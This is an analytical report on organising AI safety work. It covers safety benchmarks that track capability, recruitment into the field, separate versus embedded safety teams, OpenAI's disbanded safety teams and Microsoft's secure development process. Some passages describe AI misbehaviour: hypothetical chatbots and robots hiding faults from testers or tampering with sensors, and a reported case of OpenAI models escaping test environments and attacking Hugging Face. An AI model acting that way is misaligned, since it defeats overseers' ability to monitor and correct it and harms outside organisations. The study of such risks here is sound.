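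Calibration is a good example of how a safety measure can end up rewarding capability. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives an answer with 70 per cent confidence, it is right 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. If a model always has confidence c and is right with probability a, then:

Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

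The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain but right only 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, but gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

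### What a high correlation means

A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure something that matters for safety. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer myths is safer for patients, even if its maker only trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy. Christiano made a similar argument about faults that companies will fix anyway.

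The correlations also don't prove that capability caused the better safety scores. A company that can afford to train a very large model can probably afford more safety training too, and comparing finished models can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that training.

Ren and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports when they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research. If MT-Bench mostly measures capability, it would probably miss a system that understands its user but is not trying to help. That is a reason to build a better test, but it isn't evidence about whether such a system could exist. The study also left out work on making models transparent, the most common topic of safety papers, because that area had no well-established benchmarks.

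### Later evidence on safety benchmarks

The models in *Safetywashing* are more than two years old, but later studies support some of its findings. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety on this test and general language ability. This fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that tests of what a model tends to do may correlate less with capability than tests of what it knows.

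Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on how it is scored. The benchmark R-Judge gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks which were unsafe. Models' average success on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they correctly recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's official score has a further weakness, because a model that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested received.

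Small samples can mislead. The correlation was 0.85 with the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their middling correlations deserve less trust than the very high or very low ones.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

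A computer scientist with half a day a week for safety will probably work on a benchmark. If she raises a "bias" score by making the model better at reasoning, she has done capability research without meaning to. Before she starts, a specialist could check whether a larger model from the same family, with no new safety method, gets a higher score. If it does, the computer scientist should probably choose another benchmark.

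### Whether open recruitment leads to easy problems

Better benchmarks do not help with a problem that nobody knows how to measure. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most safety researchers avoid such problems. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

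In one of his examples, two newcomers get short grants. One works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. The other picks an easier problem, gets some results and wins another grant. The field therefore fills with people working on easy problems, even if nobody meant to favour such problems.

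Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 60 per cent of those remaining on the hard problem give up, compared with 20 per cent on the easy one. After three years, about 3 people are still working on the hard problem and 26 on the easy one.

Wentworth also thinks that newcomers avoid the hardest part of a problem as soon as they see it. For example, a capable system might tamper with the sensors its developers use to check on it. Someone who notices this but doesn't know where to begin may assume that the sensors work and solve the simpler problem instead.

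He mainly blames recruitment. He says most newcomers have come through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks the core problems require roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, which even a doctorate in machine learning doesn't usually provide. If he is right, the hundred computer scientists might make no progress on these problems, and the university should look for a few exceptional physicists. He would also like these physicists to form their own community, mostly separate from the current field.

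Wentworth gives no data for any of this, and he mostly assumes that the field is working on the wrong problems. A critical reviewer of his post says he is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer adds that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible, since researchers should consider where they can make progress. The slow growth of agent foundations is consistent with Wentworth's account, but also with people having tried this approach and found others more useful.

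His argument applies to specialists as well as occasional contributors, because many of the people he criticises work on safety full time. Specialists who had to publish every year to keep their jobs would also drift towards easy problems. A university that wants them to attempt hard ones should offer long contracts.

### Making hard problems easier to work on

Supporters of pragmatic AI safety, an approach dating from 2022, would deal with hard problems differently. Most machine-learning researchers make progress by improving a score on an agreed task. They are unlikely to take up a safety problem that nobody can state in this form, however important it is, but thousands may work on it once somebody can. Supporters therefore want specialists to turn vague worries into smaller problems that keep what made the original difficult. In the same way, an engineer who wants a faster bicycle can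 test it in a wind tunnel, which leaves out the road but keeps the air resistance.

On this view, spending years perfecting one safety method is also risky, because a new kind of AI system may make it useless. Good datasets and trained researchers are more likely to remain valuable.

Red-teaming shows that broad participation can work. It is fairly easy to score whether a chatbot obeyed a forbidden request, and many researchers have taken up the problem. But among the models that Ren and colleagues tested, the more capable ones were slightly worse at resisting such attacks. Ordinary progress therefore won't necessarily solve a problem that is popular and easy to measure.

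The two sides disagree about what gets lost when someone simplifies a problem. In the example of the cleaning robot that hides crumbs from its camera, a specialist could put a second camera where the robot can't find it. She could then invite other researchers to design ways of telling whether the robot's reports are true, and use the second camera to score their methods. Wentworth might object that this leaves out the case that matters, in which the system can fool every instrument its developers have.

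An experiment could partly settle this. Researchers could develop their methods on robots that tamper with the camera in one way, then test the same methods, unchanged, on robots that tamper in ways the researchers had not been told about. If the methods fail, the simplified problem probably left out the hard part. Success would be encouraging, but it would not show that the methods work on a system far more capable than the robots.

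### Established fields that could help

Researchers in several established fields may reduce the worst risks without thinking of their work as AI safety. In 2020, Critch rated some of these fields as much more helpful than others.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
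| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Learning among several AI agents | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The scores are out of ten. Educational value measures how much someone who wants to prevent extinction would learn from working in the area. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks we need, so even a popular area can be neglected.

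Critch gives high scores to research that would make good regulation possible. A government will struggle to require something that companies say can't be done, but this excuse is much weaker once computer scientists have published a way to do it. For example, computational social choice, the study of voting rules and other algorithms for making group decisions, could help a society decide what an AI system should do when the people it affects want different things. Critch gives low scores to areas that mainly help companies release products sooner, including preference learning and, more controversially, most work on alignment.

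These scores partly support the choice of topics by researchers at the main conferences. Interpretability is their most common topic and shares the top score for helpfulness. But alignment training, the third most common, is closely related to preference learning, which Critch scores at 1, though Christiano would probably score it far higher.

Multiplying each area's helpfulness score by its forecast neglect score gives a crude guide to where one more researcher would do the most good. Accountability comes first with 8 × 5 = 40, followed by computational social choice with 28, agent foundations with 21, interpretability with 16 and robustness with 1. Since the scores are subjective and old, a university should ask a few specialists to rescore the areas before relying on the ranking.

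It could then start with the people it already employs. Someone who studies voting rules could ask how a chatbot with millions of users should handle conflicts between their wishes. She would hardly have to change subject, so the pivot penalty should be small. Critch points out that most research on computational social choice has not been done with extinction in mind, so she may need a specialist's help to find the questions that matter most for preventing it.

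## Separate safety teams or safety work spread across a company

Companies that build AI systems also have to decide who does safety work. Their choice may matter more than a university's, because their staff can test new models first. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and engineers and wants to devote 5 per cent of their time to safety. It could set up a separate team of 50 people, with its own budget and management. Or it could embed the work in the teams that build the product, for example by putting one safety engineer in each of 50 teams or having all 1,000 people spend two hours a week on it.

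### How the two designs divide power

If an engineer notices, six weeks before a company plans to release a chatbot, that it sometimes hides its mistakes from testers, the company's response depends on who has the time, computers and authority to act.

| Question | Separate team | Embedded safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities? | The head of safety | The manager of each product or research team |
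| Who controls staff and computing power? | The head of safety, within limits set by the company's leaders | The manager of each team |
| Who sees problems early? | Mainly the builders, who then have to tell the safety team | The people with safety tasks, as they build |
| Who can delay a release? | The company's leaders, unless they have given the head of safety that power | Usually the manager who also has to meet the deadline |
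| Who gets the blame for a missed fault? | The safety team, even if nobody told it about the fault | Possibly nobody in particular |

The main advantage of embedded work is finding problems sooner. An engineer who is training the chatbot may notice the fault on the day it appears, and can change the training before anyone builds a product on the model. A separate team may not see the model until it is nearly finished, when fixing the fault would delay the release. The team also relies on the builders to share what they know, and the builders may not share much if they see its members as inspectors.

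A separate team is better at protecting time for safety work. Its members can spend two years on a fault that no customer has complained about, the kind that worries Christiano most. An embedded safety engineer usually has a manager whose job is to get the product out. Six weeks before the release, the manager asks her to help with an urgent bug, and then with another. Each request is reasonable, and nobody decides to cancel the safety work, but by the release date she has done hardly any of it.

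Leaders can easily ignore a separate safety team. The team can report worrying findings about a chatbot, and the head of product can release it anyway. Leaders can also abolish the team in a single decision, whereas to end embedded safety work they would have to change what dozens of teams do. But people notice when a company abolishes a team, while embedded work can dwindle for months before anyone outside the company finds out.

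### When everyone is responsible

Embedded work also suffers from diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. Game theorists model this simply as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n engineers have all noticed that the chatbot hides its mistakes. An engineer who reports it loses c, perhaps by spending time and annoying a manager. If nobody reports it, each of them suffers a larger loss, v. None of them knows what the others will do.

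If an engineer were sure that a colleague would report the fault, she would stay quiet, and if she were sure that nobody else would, she would report it herself. When everyone behaves alike, the model settles where the cost of reporting equals the expected loss from staying quiet:

c = v × qⁿ⁻¹

Here q is the chance that any one engineer stays quiet, so qⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all her colleagues do. The chance that nobody reports the fault is qⁿ, which equals (c ÷ v) raised to the power n ÷ (n − 1).

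Suppose an engineer loses ten times as much from an unreported fault as from reporting it. An engineer who is the only one to know about the fault will always report it. If two engineers know, there is a 1 per cent chance that neither reports it. If ten know, each stays quiet 77 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody reports it is about 8 per cent.

The model assumes that all ten people have noticed the fault and don't discuss it. In a real company, ten people are more likely than one to notice a fault, and they usually talk to each other. Embedding safety work can therefore make a company better at finding faults but worse at acting on them. The obvious remedy, which is possible under either design, is to name one person for each release who has to collect the reports and decide what to do about them.

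### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI has tried both designs, and some of its former staff have publicly described what went wrong. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, announced a new team. They gave themselves four years to work out how to make AI systems follow human intentions even when the systems are much smarter than people.

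They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use huge amounts of computing power to let it do much of the work. To check their methods, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods detected them. To support this work, OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023, to be used over four years.

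The team was meant to do only part of OpenAI's safety work. Leike and Sutskever expected many other teams to contribute, and the company's existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT continued separately. They also wanted to recruit successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. They were betting that these researchers could switch to alignment without becoming much less effective, at least if they joined a group of specialists.

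The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024) investigated its end for Fortune magazine in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing six people familiar with the team's work who said that it never got close to the promised share. The team received much less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI's leaders reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

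The promise was vague, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or only 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The 20 per cent also applied only to computing power the company had already secured, so if the total later grew tenfold, 20 units would be 2 per cent of it.

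The team also depended heavily on Sutskever's influence. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff objected, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after this, though another said it had been a problem from the start. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody senior enough to argue successfully for its share of computing power.

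Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

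Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They wanted rigorous testing, a close link between safety and capability research, and more attention to the models OpenAI was then developing than to theories about future ones. Kohli might agree with much of this, but Christiano might reply that work on current products would miss the faults the team had set out to study.

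The team probably lacked computing power, since six people gave Kahn similar accounts and Leike complained of the same problem under his own name. Kahn's sources were anonymous, however, and some of them feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. It is harder to know whether leaders thought the research unpromising or wanted the chips for something else.

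Either way, a team with its own leaders and staff still relied on other executives for the resource it needed most. The separate design did make OpenAI's promise easier to check, because the company had named a team and a percentage that a journalist could compare with what the team received. That comparison would have been impossible if the company had promised only to make safety part of everybody's job.

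Specialists who joined a company to work on one problem have less reason to stay when it gives them another, so they may not stay if they are moved to other teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders, estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of its roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He told Fortune (2024) that they had not coordinated their departures and that he thought people were "individually giving up". His estimate may be rough, and it doesn't show why each person left.

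### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI kept creating safety teams and then dividing them up. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian news report from Adnkronos, lists AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as the next two teams OpenAI disbanded after Superalignment.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | Where the people or the work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Disbanded Superalignment | About 25 people moved to other teams |
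| Later in 2024 | Disbanded AGI Readiness | Other teams |
| February 2026 | Disbanded Mission Alignment | Six or seven people moved to other teams, and its leader became "chief futurist" |
| Early July 2026 | Merged its safety and research organisations | All safety teams now report to a vice-president of research and safety |
| Late July 2026 | Divided the work on catastrophic risks by subject | Senior staff in existing teams |

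OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in 2024 to help keep its models safe and in line with human values. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports that the company called the team's end a routine reorganisation.

The merger of July 2026 affected many more people. Mia Glaese took charge of both research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted to integrate safety with the development of new models. He said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions" (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026).

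This is a good argument for embedding safety work. A head of safety outside the research organisation can only ask a research team to stop training a model that behaves badly, whereas Glaese can presumably order the team to stop. But she is also responsible for keeping research on schedule. If fixing a fault would take two months, she has to weigh safety against the delay, and staff outside her organisation may never hear about the conflict.

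Later that month OpenAI changed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part of a restructuring before the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both accounts agree that different senior people now handle biological risk and cybersecurity.

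Constantin worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. OpenAI replied that the leaders for each subject all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Whether this is enough depends on how much time Jain and her staff have to consider the risks together. For example, a model might be able to break into a laboratory's computers and also explain the files it found there. One expert could judge its hacking skills tolerable and another could accept its knowledge of biology, even though the combination was dangerous. The old team could have missed this too, but looking for such combinations was more clearly its job.

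Even a sensible reorganisation disrupts safety work. Engineers who knew whom to ask about a strange test result may have to find someone new. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed four people who had recently left OpenAI after leading work on safety, ethics or alignment, including Heidecke and Achiam, the chief futurist. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, stayed but moved to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves.

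OpenAI does much the same with teams that don't work on safety, so this history doesn't show that it dislikes safety teams in particular. In November 2026, it split up its robotics team and moved the researchers into Chen's core research group, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*. OpenAI said this would speed up work on robots. It had already closed one robotics team in 2020 and started another in 2024.

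OpenAI's leaders may therefore just prefer large research groups to small separate teams. Even so, safety teams have more to lose from this preference. If robots become profitable, the company will have a strong commercial reason to rebuild its robotics team, as it did in 2024. It may have no such reason to revive research on a fault that customers can't see.

### Who can delay a release

Finding a fault early achieves little if nobody with the power to act on it listens. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and they added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out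 of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

The two employees noticed a danger while the work was still going on, as supporters of embedded work hope employees will. But the executives who received the warning also wanted to meet the release date. We don't know whether the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the attack, and the account comes from unnamed staff and messages the reporters saw.

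The warnings came months before the July 2026 merger, so the episode does not show that the merger was a mistake. It also does not show whether the previous arrangement was safer. Stan points out that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years, so we can't treat the merger as a clean switch from one design to the other.

Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases of their models escaping from test environments and attacking other computers. Kokotajlo, however, told the reporters that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, and blamed poor security and careless training. To learn whether separate safety teams work better than safety work spread across a company, we would need to know how many tests each company ran, how dangerous the tests were and who was in charge of them.

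OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a more formal process, with a safety review before each stage of a model's development and use. An internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board oversee the process. The company has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so leaders who run safety and research together can delay a release. However, they did this after an attack that made news worldwide. A harder test would be whether they delay a profitable model because of a fault unknown outside the company.

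Employees who disagree with such decisions can warn outsiders, but they risk their jobs. In October 2026 Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang announced that OpenAI had dismissed them from its safety research. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was that he kept warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

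OpenAI's research leaders rejected this in a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the evidence.

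Whatever the truth, other employees may become more cautious. In the volunteer's dilemma, the more each person stands to lose by reporting, the more likely it is that nobody speaks up. With ten engineers, if that personal loss rises from a tenth to a third of what each would lose if nobody reported, the chance that all stay quiet rises from about 8 to about 30 per cent. This applies to separate safety teams as well as embedded staff, since both work for the company whose product they are criticising.

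Other staff left by choice. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same period because of its culture and what he saw as an unsafe approach to developing AI. He wrote in The Atlantic that before anyone builds systems far more capable than today's, researchers need new science to ensure that more advanced models make safe decisions. That work is close to the task OpenAI gave the Superalignment team in 2023.

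### Counting safety staff at four companies

AI companies might be easier to compare if they published how many people they have working on safety. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the biggest ones for these numbers. They declined, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people who seemed to work on safety. Its definition of safety was broad and included keeping AI systems in line with human values, making them secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most 3.4 per cent of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373, nearly a third.

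The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai tried to be generous by considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who took part in bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws). Some of these people are not permanent employees. But Glass.ai will also have missed staff who don't describe their work online, and a company may not want them to.

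OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but none supplied better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind described an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic objected that the figure of 119 materially understated how many people had a day job reducing the risks of advanced AI. If so, Glass.ai missed some full-time staff, and Anthropic could correct the figure by publishing its own. Anthropic also objected that all its key teams worked on safety, which was "not siloed into one function". A more accurate count of full-time specialists would not answer this second objection.

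The company with 1,000 researchers and engineers shows why. If it has a separate team of 50, a perfect count of safety staff is 50. If all 1,000 people spend two hours a week on safety instead, they do the same number of hours of safety work, but the count is zero. If deadlines then reduce those two hours to 12 minutes, the company does a tenth as much safety work, and the count is still zero. An outsider who sees only the count can't tell whether the company does a lot of safety work or almost none.

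Anthropic uses both designs. Besides its Alignment Science team, it had a Safeguards Research Team whose head, Mrinank Sharma, left in February 2026. In his farewell note, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, because of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. One person's note is weak evidence about a whole company, but it suggests that members of separate safety teams can feel pressure to compromise even when the company also spreads safety work widely.

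Headcounts are also a poor guide to how much people achieve. The columnist in Mint points out that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and that about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins, at a company of about 4,000. The columnist argues from these examples that companies get a lot of praise for small efforts. But the examples also suggest that a small group can achieve a lot if it has a clear problem and enough support. Superalignment had a clear problem and about 25 people, but it lacked the computing power.

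Companies that spread safety work across their teams could publish other figures. They could ask a random sample of staff each month how many hours they spent on safety, and have an outside auditor check the answers. They could also report how many serious faults they found before release, who found them and how often a fault delayed a product. They would need to state in advance how much computing power safety research would get each year and what counted as safety research, so that nobody could later dispute what a promise of 20 per cent meant.

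## What computer security and safety engineering show

Opponents of making AI safety a separate discipline sometimes cite computer security as a warning. They argue that most programmers never learned to think about attackers, so they wrote software with many vulnerabilities, and a separate profession of security specialists has spent decades patching the worst of them. If AI safety follows the same course, machine-learning researchers may build dangerous systems and leave specialists to fix them afterwards.

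Developers still create security flaws much faster than they can fix them, according to Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), though Veracode sells security testing and has a reason to stress the problem. But some companies have changed how programmers and security specialists work together, and Microsoft has described in detail how it did so.

### Microsoft's halt to Windows development

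In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent a memo to all staff. He wanted Microsoft's products to be as reliable and secure as the electricity supply, according to the company's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). In the last week of that month, about four of Microsoft's security experts trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows. According to an interview in DevX, they filled a room for about 950 people ten times, with specialised courses for programmers, testers and managers.

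From 1 February these people stopped their usual work and looked for security flaws. Cherry (2002) reported in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* that the Windows division suspended work on its next server system for a month. According to a timeline in eWeek, Microsoft took more than 70 development teams off their projects and delayed the release of its server products in March. If all 8,500 people spent the whole month on security, they did about 700 years of work. A hundred computer scientists who each gave half a day a week would need 70 years to do as much.

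The teams began with threat models. To make one, programmers list what an attacker might want from a component, how the attacker could reach it, how likely an attack is and what would stop it. Suppose the component displays pictures that arrive by email. An attacker could send a file too large for the memory the program has set aside, so that the excess data overwrites part of the program and takes control of the computer. Security experts call this a buffer overrun, and a programmer who knows about it can prevent it by checking the file's size first.

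*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) says that Microsoft had a central security team well before 2002. That year, the company's leaders allowed the team to require time from everyone else. Lipner and Howard, who both worked on security at Microsoft, think the halt would have been much harder without the leaders' support. The earlier flaws are therefore weak evidence against having specialists, because Microsoft had not yet made its programmers act on what the specialists knew.

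However, one month was not enough. Russ Cooper, who had watched Microsoft's security for years, said in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) that the company had to do more.

### The checks that became compulsory

Microsoft turned the emergency measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. By 2005 it was making the process compulsory for any software that handled personal information, connected to a network or was meant for use in an organisation. Games for very young children were exempt. The process divides the work between each product team and the central security team.

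| Stage | Product team | Central security team |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets security goals | Assigns an adviser, who stays until release |
| Design | Makes threat models and switches off features that few users need | Answers questions through the adviser |
| Writing code | Follows coding rules, runs automatic checks and reviews the code | Maintains the process and teaches it to engineers |
| Testing | Searches old and new code for flaws | Continues to advise |
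| Before release | Supplies information and staff for the review | Carries out a Final Security Review |
| After release | Fixes reported flaws | Investigates what caused them |

Engineers who work on this software must also take a security course every year, because attackers keep finding new methods. Lipner and Howard say that new graduates generally lacked the skills to write secure software. Even those who had studied security were more likely to know about encryption than about buffer overruns.

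The central team carries out the Final Security Review two to six months before the software is finished. The reviewers tell the product team and the company's top managers how well the software is likely to withstand attack, rather than simply passing or failing it. If they find a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to fix each flaw and also correct whatever caused the pattern, such as poor training.

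Lipner and Howard's colleagues agreed that threat modelling was the most important part of the process. They considered penetration testing, in which experts attack nearly complete software, a much less effective way to make software secure. If the testers find many flaws, the earlier stages have failed.

This is a warning for AI safety, because red-teaming, one of the most common topics of safety papers, closely resembles penetration testing. A company that relies on red teams to find faults in finished models is doing roughly what critics of a separate discipline fear. But it may have few alternatives. A programmer can read the code that opens a picture and see that a check is missing, but nobody wrote a chatbot's behaviour line by line, so its makers often have to attack it to find out what it will do.

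### Vulnerabilities before and after

To see whether the process worked, Lipner and Howard counted security bulletins, Microsoft's notices about flaws in its products. They compared the first year of Windows 2000, which predated the process, with the first year of Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to go through most of it. They also counted bulletins before and after updates that followed security reviews, using 24-month periods for a database product and 18-month periods for an email product.

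"The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle" reports fewer and less serious vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software after the company built security work into its development process. The web server in Windows Server 2003 had one security bulletin in its first two years, for a flaw in a component that Microsoft did not install by default.

Lipner and Howard call these results encouraging but say it is too early for firm conclusions, because the numbers were small and the periods short. They also had no comparison group, and other companies' software might have improved over the same years without such a process.

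Bulletins also cover only the flaws that somebody has found. Lipner told eWeek, as praise for the process, that it had "driven security researchers to look elsewhere". Researchers may well have left because flaws in Microsoft's products had become harder to find, but if fewer people were looking, the number of bulletins could have fallen further than the number of flaws.

Even if the whole improvement was real, we can't credit it to the training, because Microsoft introduced courses, automatic tools, threat models and reviews at nearly the same time, and also switched off features that attackers could use. The first Final Security Review had a large effect on which features of Windows Server 2003 were on by default. The results are some evidence for the combined measures, which involved both general engineers and specialists, but not for training everyone and then dismissing the specialists.

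Microsoft kept its security specialists. In 2014 it moved the central group into an engineering division, but the group remained responsible for the secure development process across the company, according to Microsoft's *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014). By 2022 Microsoft had more than 8,500 security experts. Many of them defend networks instead of improving products, so we can't infer from the figure how many specialists the development process needs.

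### Security champions

A small central security team can't attend every product team's meetings, so many companies have security champions. These are ordinary developers, testers or managers who take an interest in security and link their team to the specialists. A champion in the team whose code displays pictures might notice a missing size check herself but ask a specialist about an unfamiliar attack.

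The main figures come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which has surveyed companies' software security practices since 2008. The 2013 edition covered 67 companies and found an average of 1.4 full-time specialists per 100 developers, according to ADTmag's *BSIMM-V* (2013). Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) counted about 3,600 members of central security groups, 7,500 champions and 270,000 developers at 130 companies, or 1.3 specialists and 2.8 champions per 100 developers.

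Black Duck (2025) reports a combined total of 11,100 security professionals for 270,000 developers at 121 organisations, or 4.1 per 100 developers. The 2023 report used the same total for specialists and champions together. The next edition, Black Duck (2026), covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers.

At the 2023 ratios, a company with 1,000 engineers would have 13 specialists and 28 champions. An AI company shouldn't treat this as a target, because many of these specialists help developers use existing methods, while much of AI safety still consists of inventing new ones.

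There is some weak evidence that champions help. Synopsys' *BSIMM Trends and Recommendations* reports that companies with champions scored on average 25 per cent higher in the 2023 survey. Black Duck's *Effective Software Security Initiatives* notes that in an earlier edition, 13 of the 15 companies with the highest scores had champions, with an average of 269 each. However, the score reflects how many security activities a company carries out, such as reviewing code, not how many flaws its products contain. Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)* shows that companies with older security programmes also tend to score higher. These companies have had longer to recruit champions and add other activities, so the champions may not have caused the higher scores.

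We also can't use the survey to determine whether a company needs a central group, because it doesn't let us compare results with and without one. Gary McGraw, who helped to create the survey, told Dark Reading that he turned away companies with nobody in charge of software security (*BSIMM Shows Secure Software Development Making Inroads*).

Chandra (2009), in *Positive impact of an SSG*, argued that a dedicated security group was not worth the cost for 95 per cent of organisations that build software. He wanted somebody to do the security work, whichever part of the organisation they belonged to. The 95 per cent is his own estimate, but the point is reasonable for a start-up with ten programmers. Lipner and Howard would accept outside consultants to help train a security team, but they prefer a team inside the company because it needs frequent contact with developers and access to confidential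 plans.

Companies may also lose interest in teaching everybody about security. All nine companies in the first BSIMM survey gave at least basic security training, but DEVOPSdigest's *Real-World AppSec Priorities Observed in BSIMM15* reports that such training had declined by the 2025 edition. The first nine were chosen because they were known to be good at security, so a wider sample may explain part of the decline.

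A company could properly test whether champions help by appointing them in a random half of its teams. A year later, outside testers who didn't know which teams had champions could look for flaws in every team's products.

### What a system safety group does

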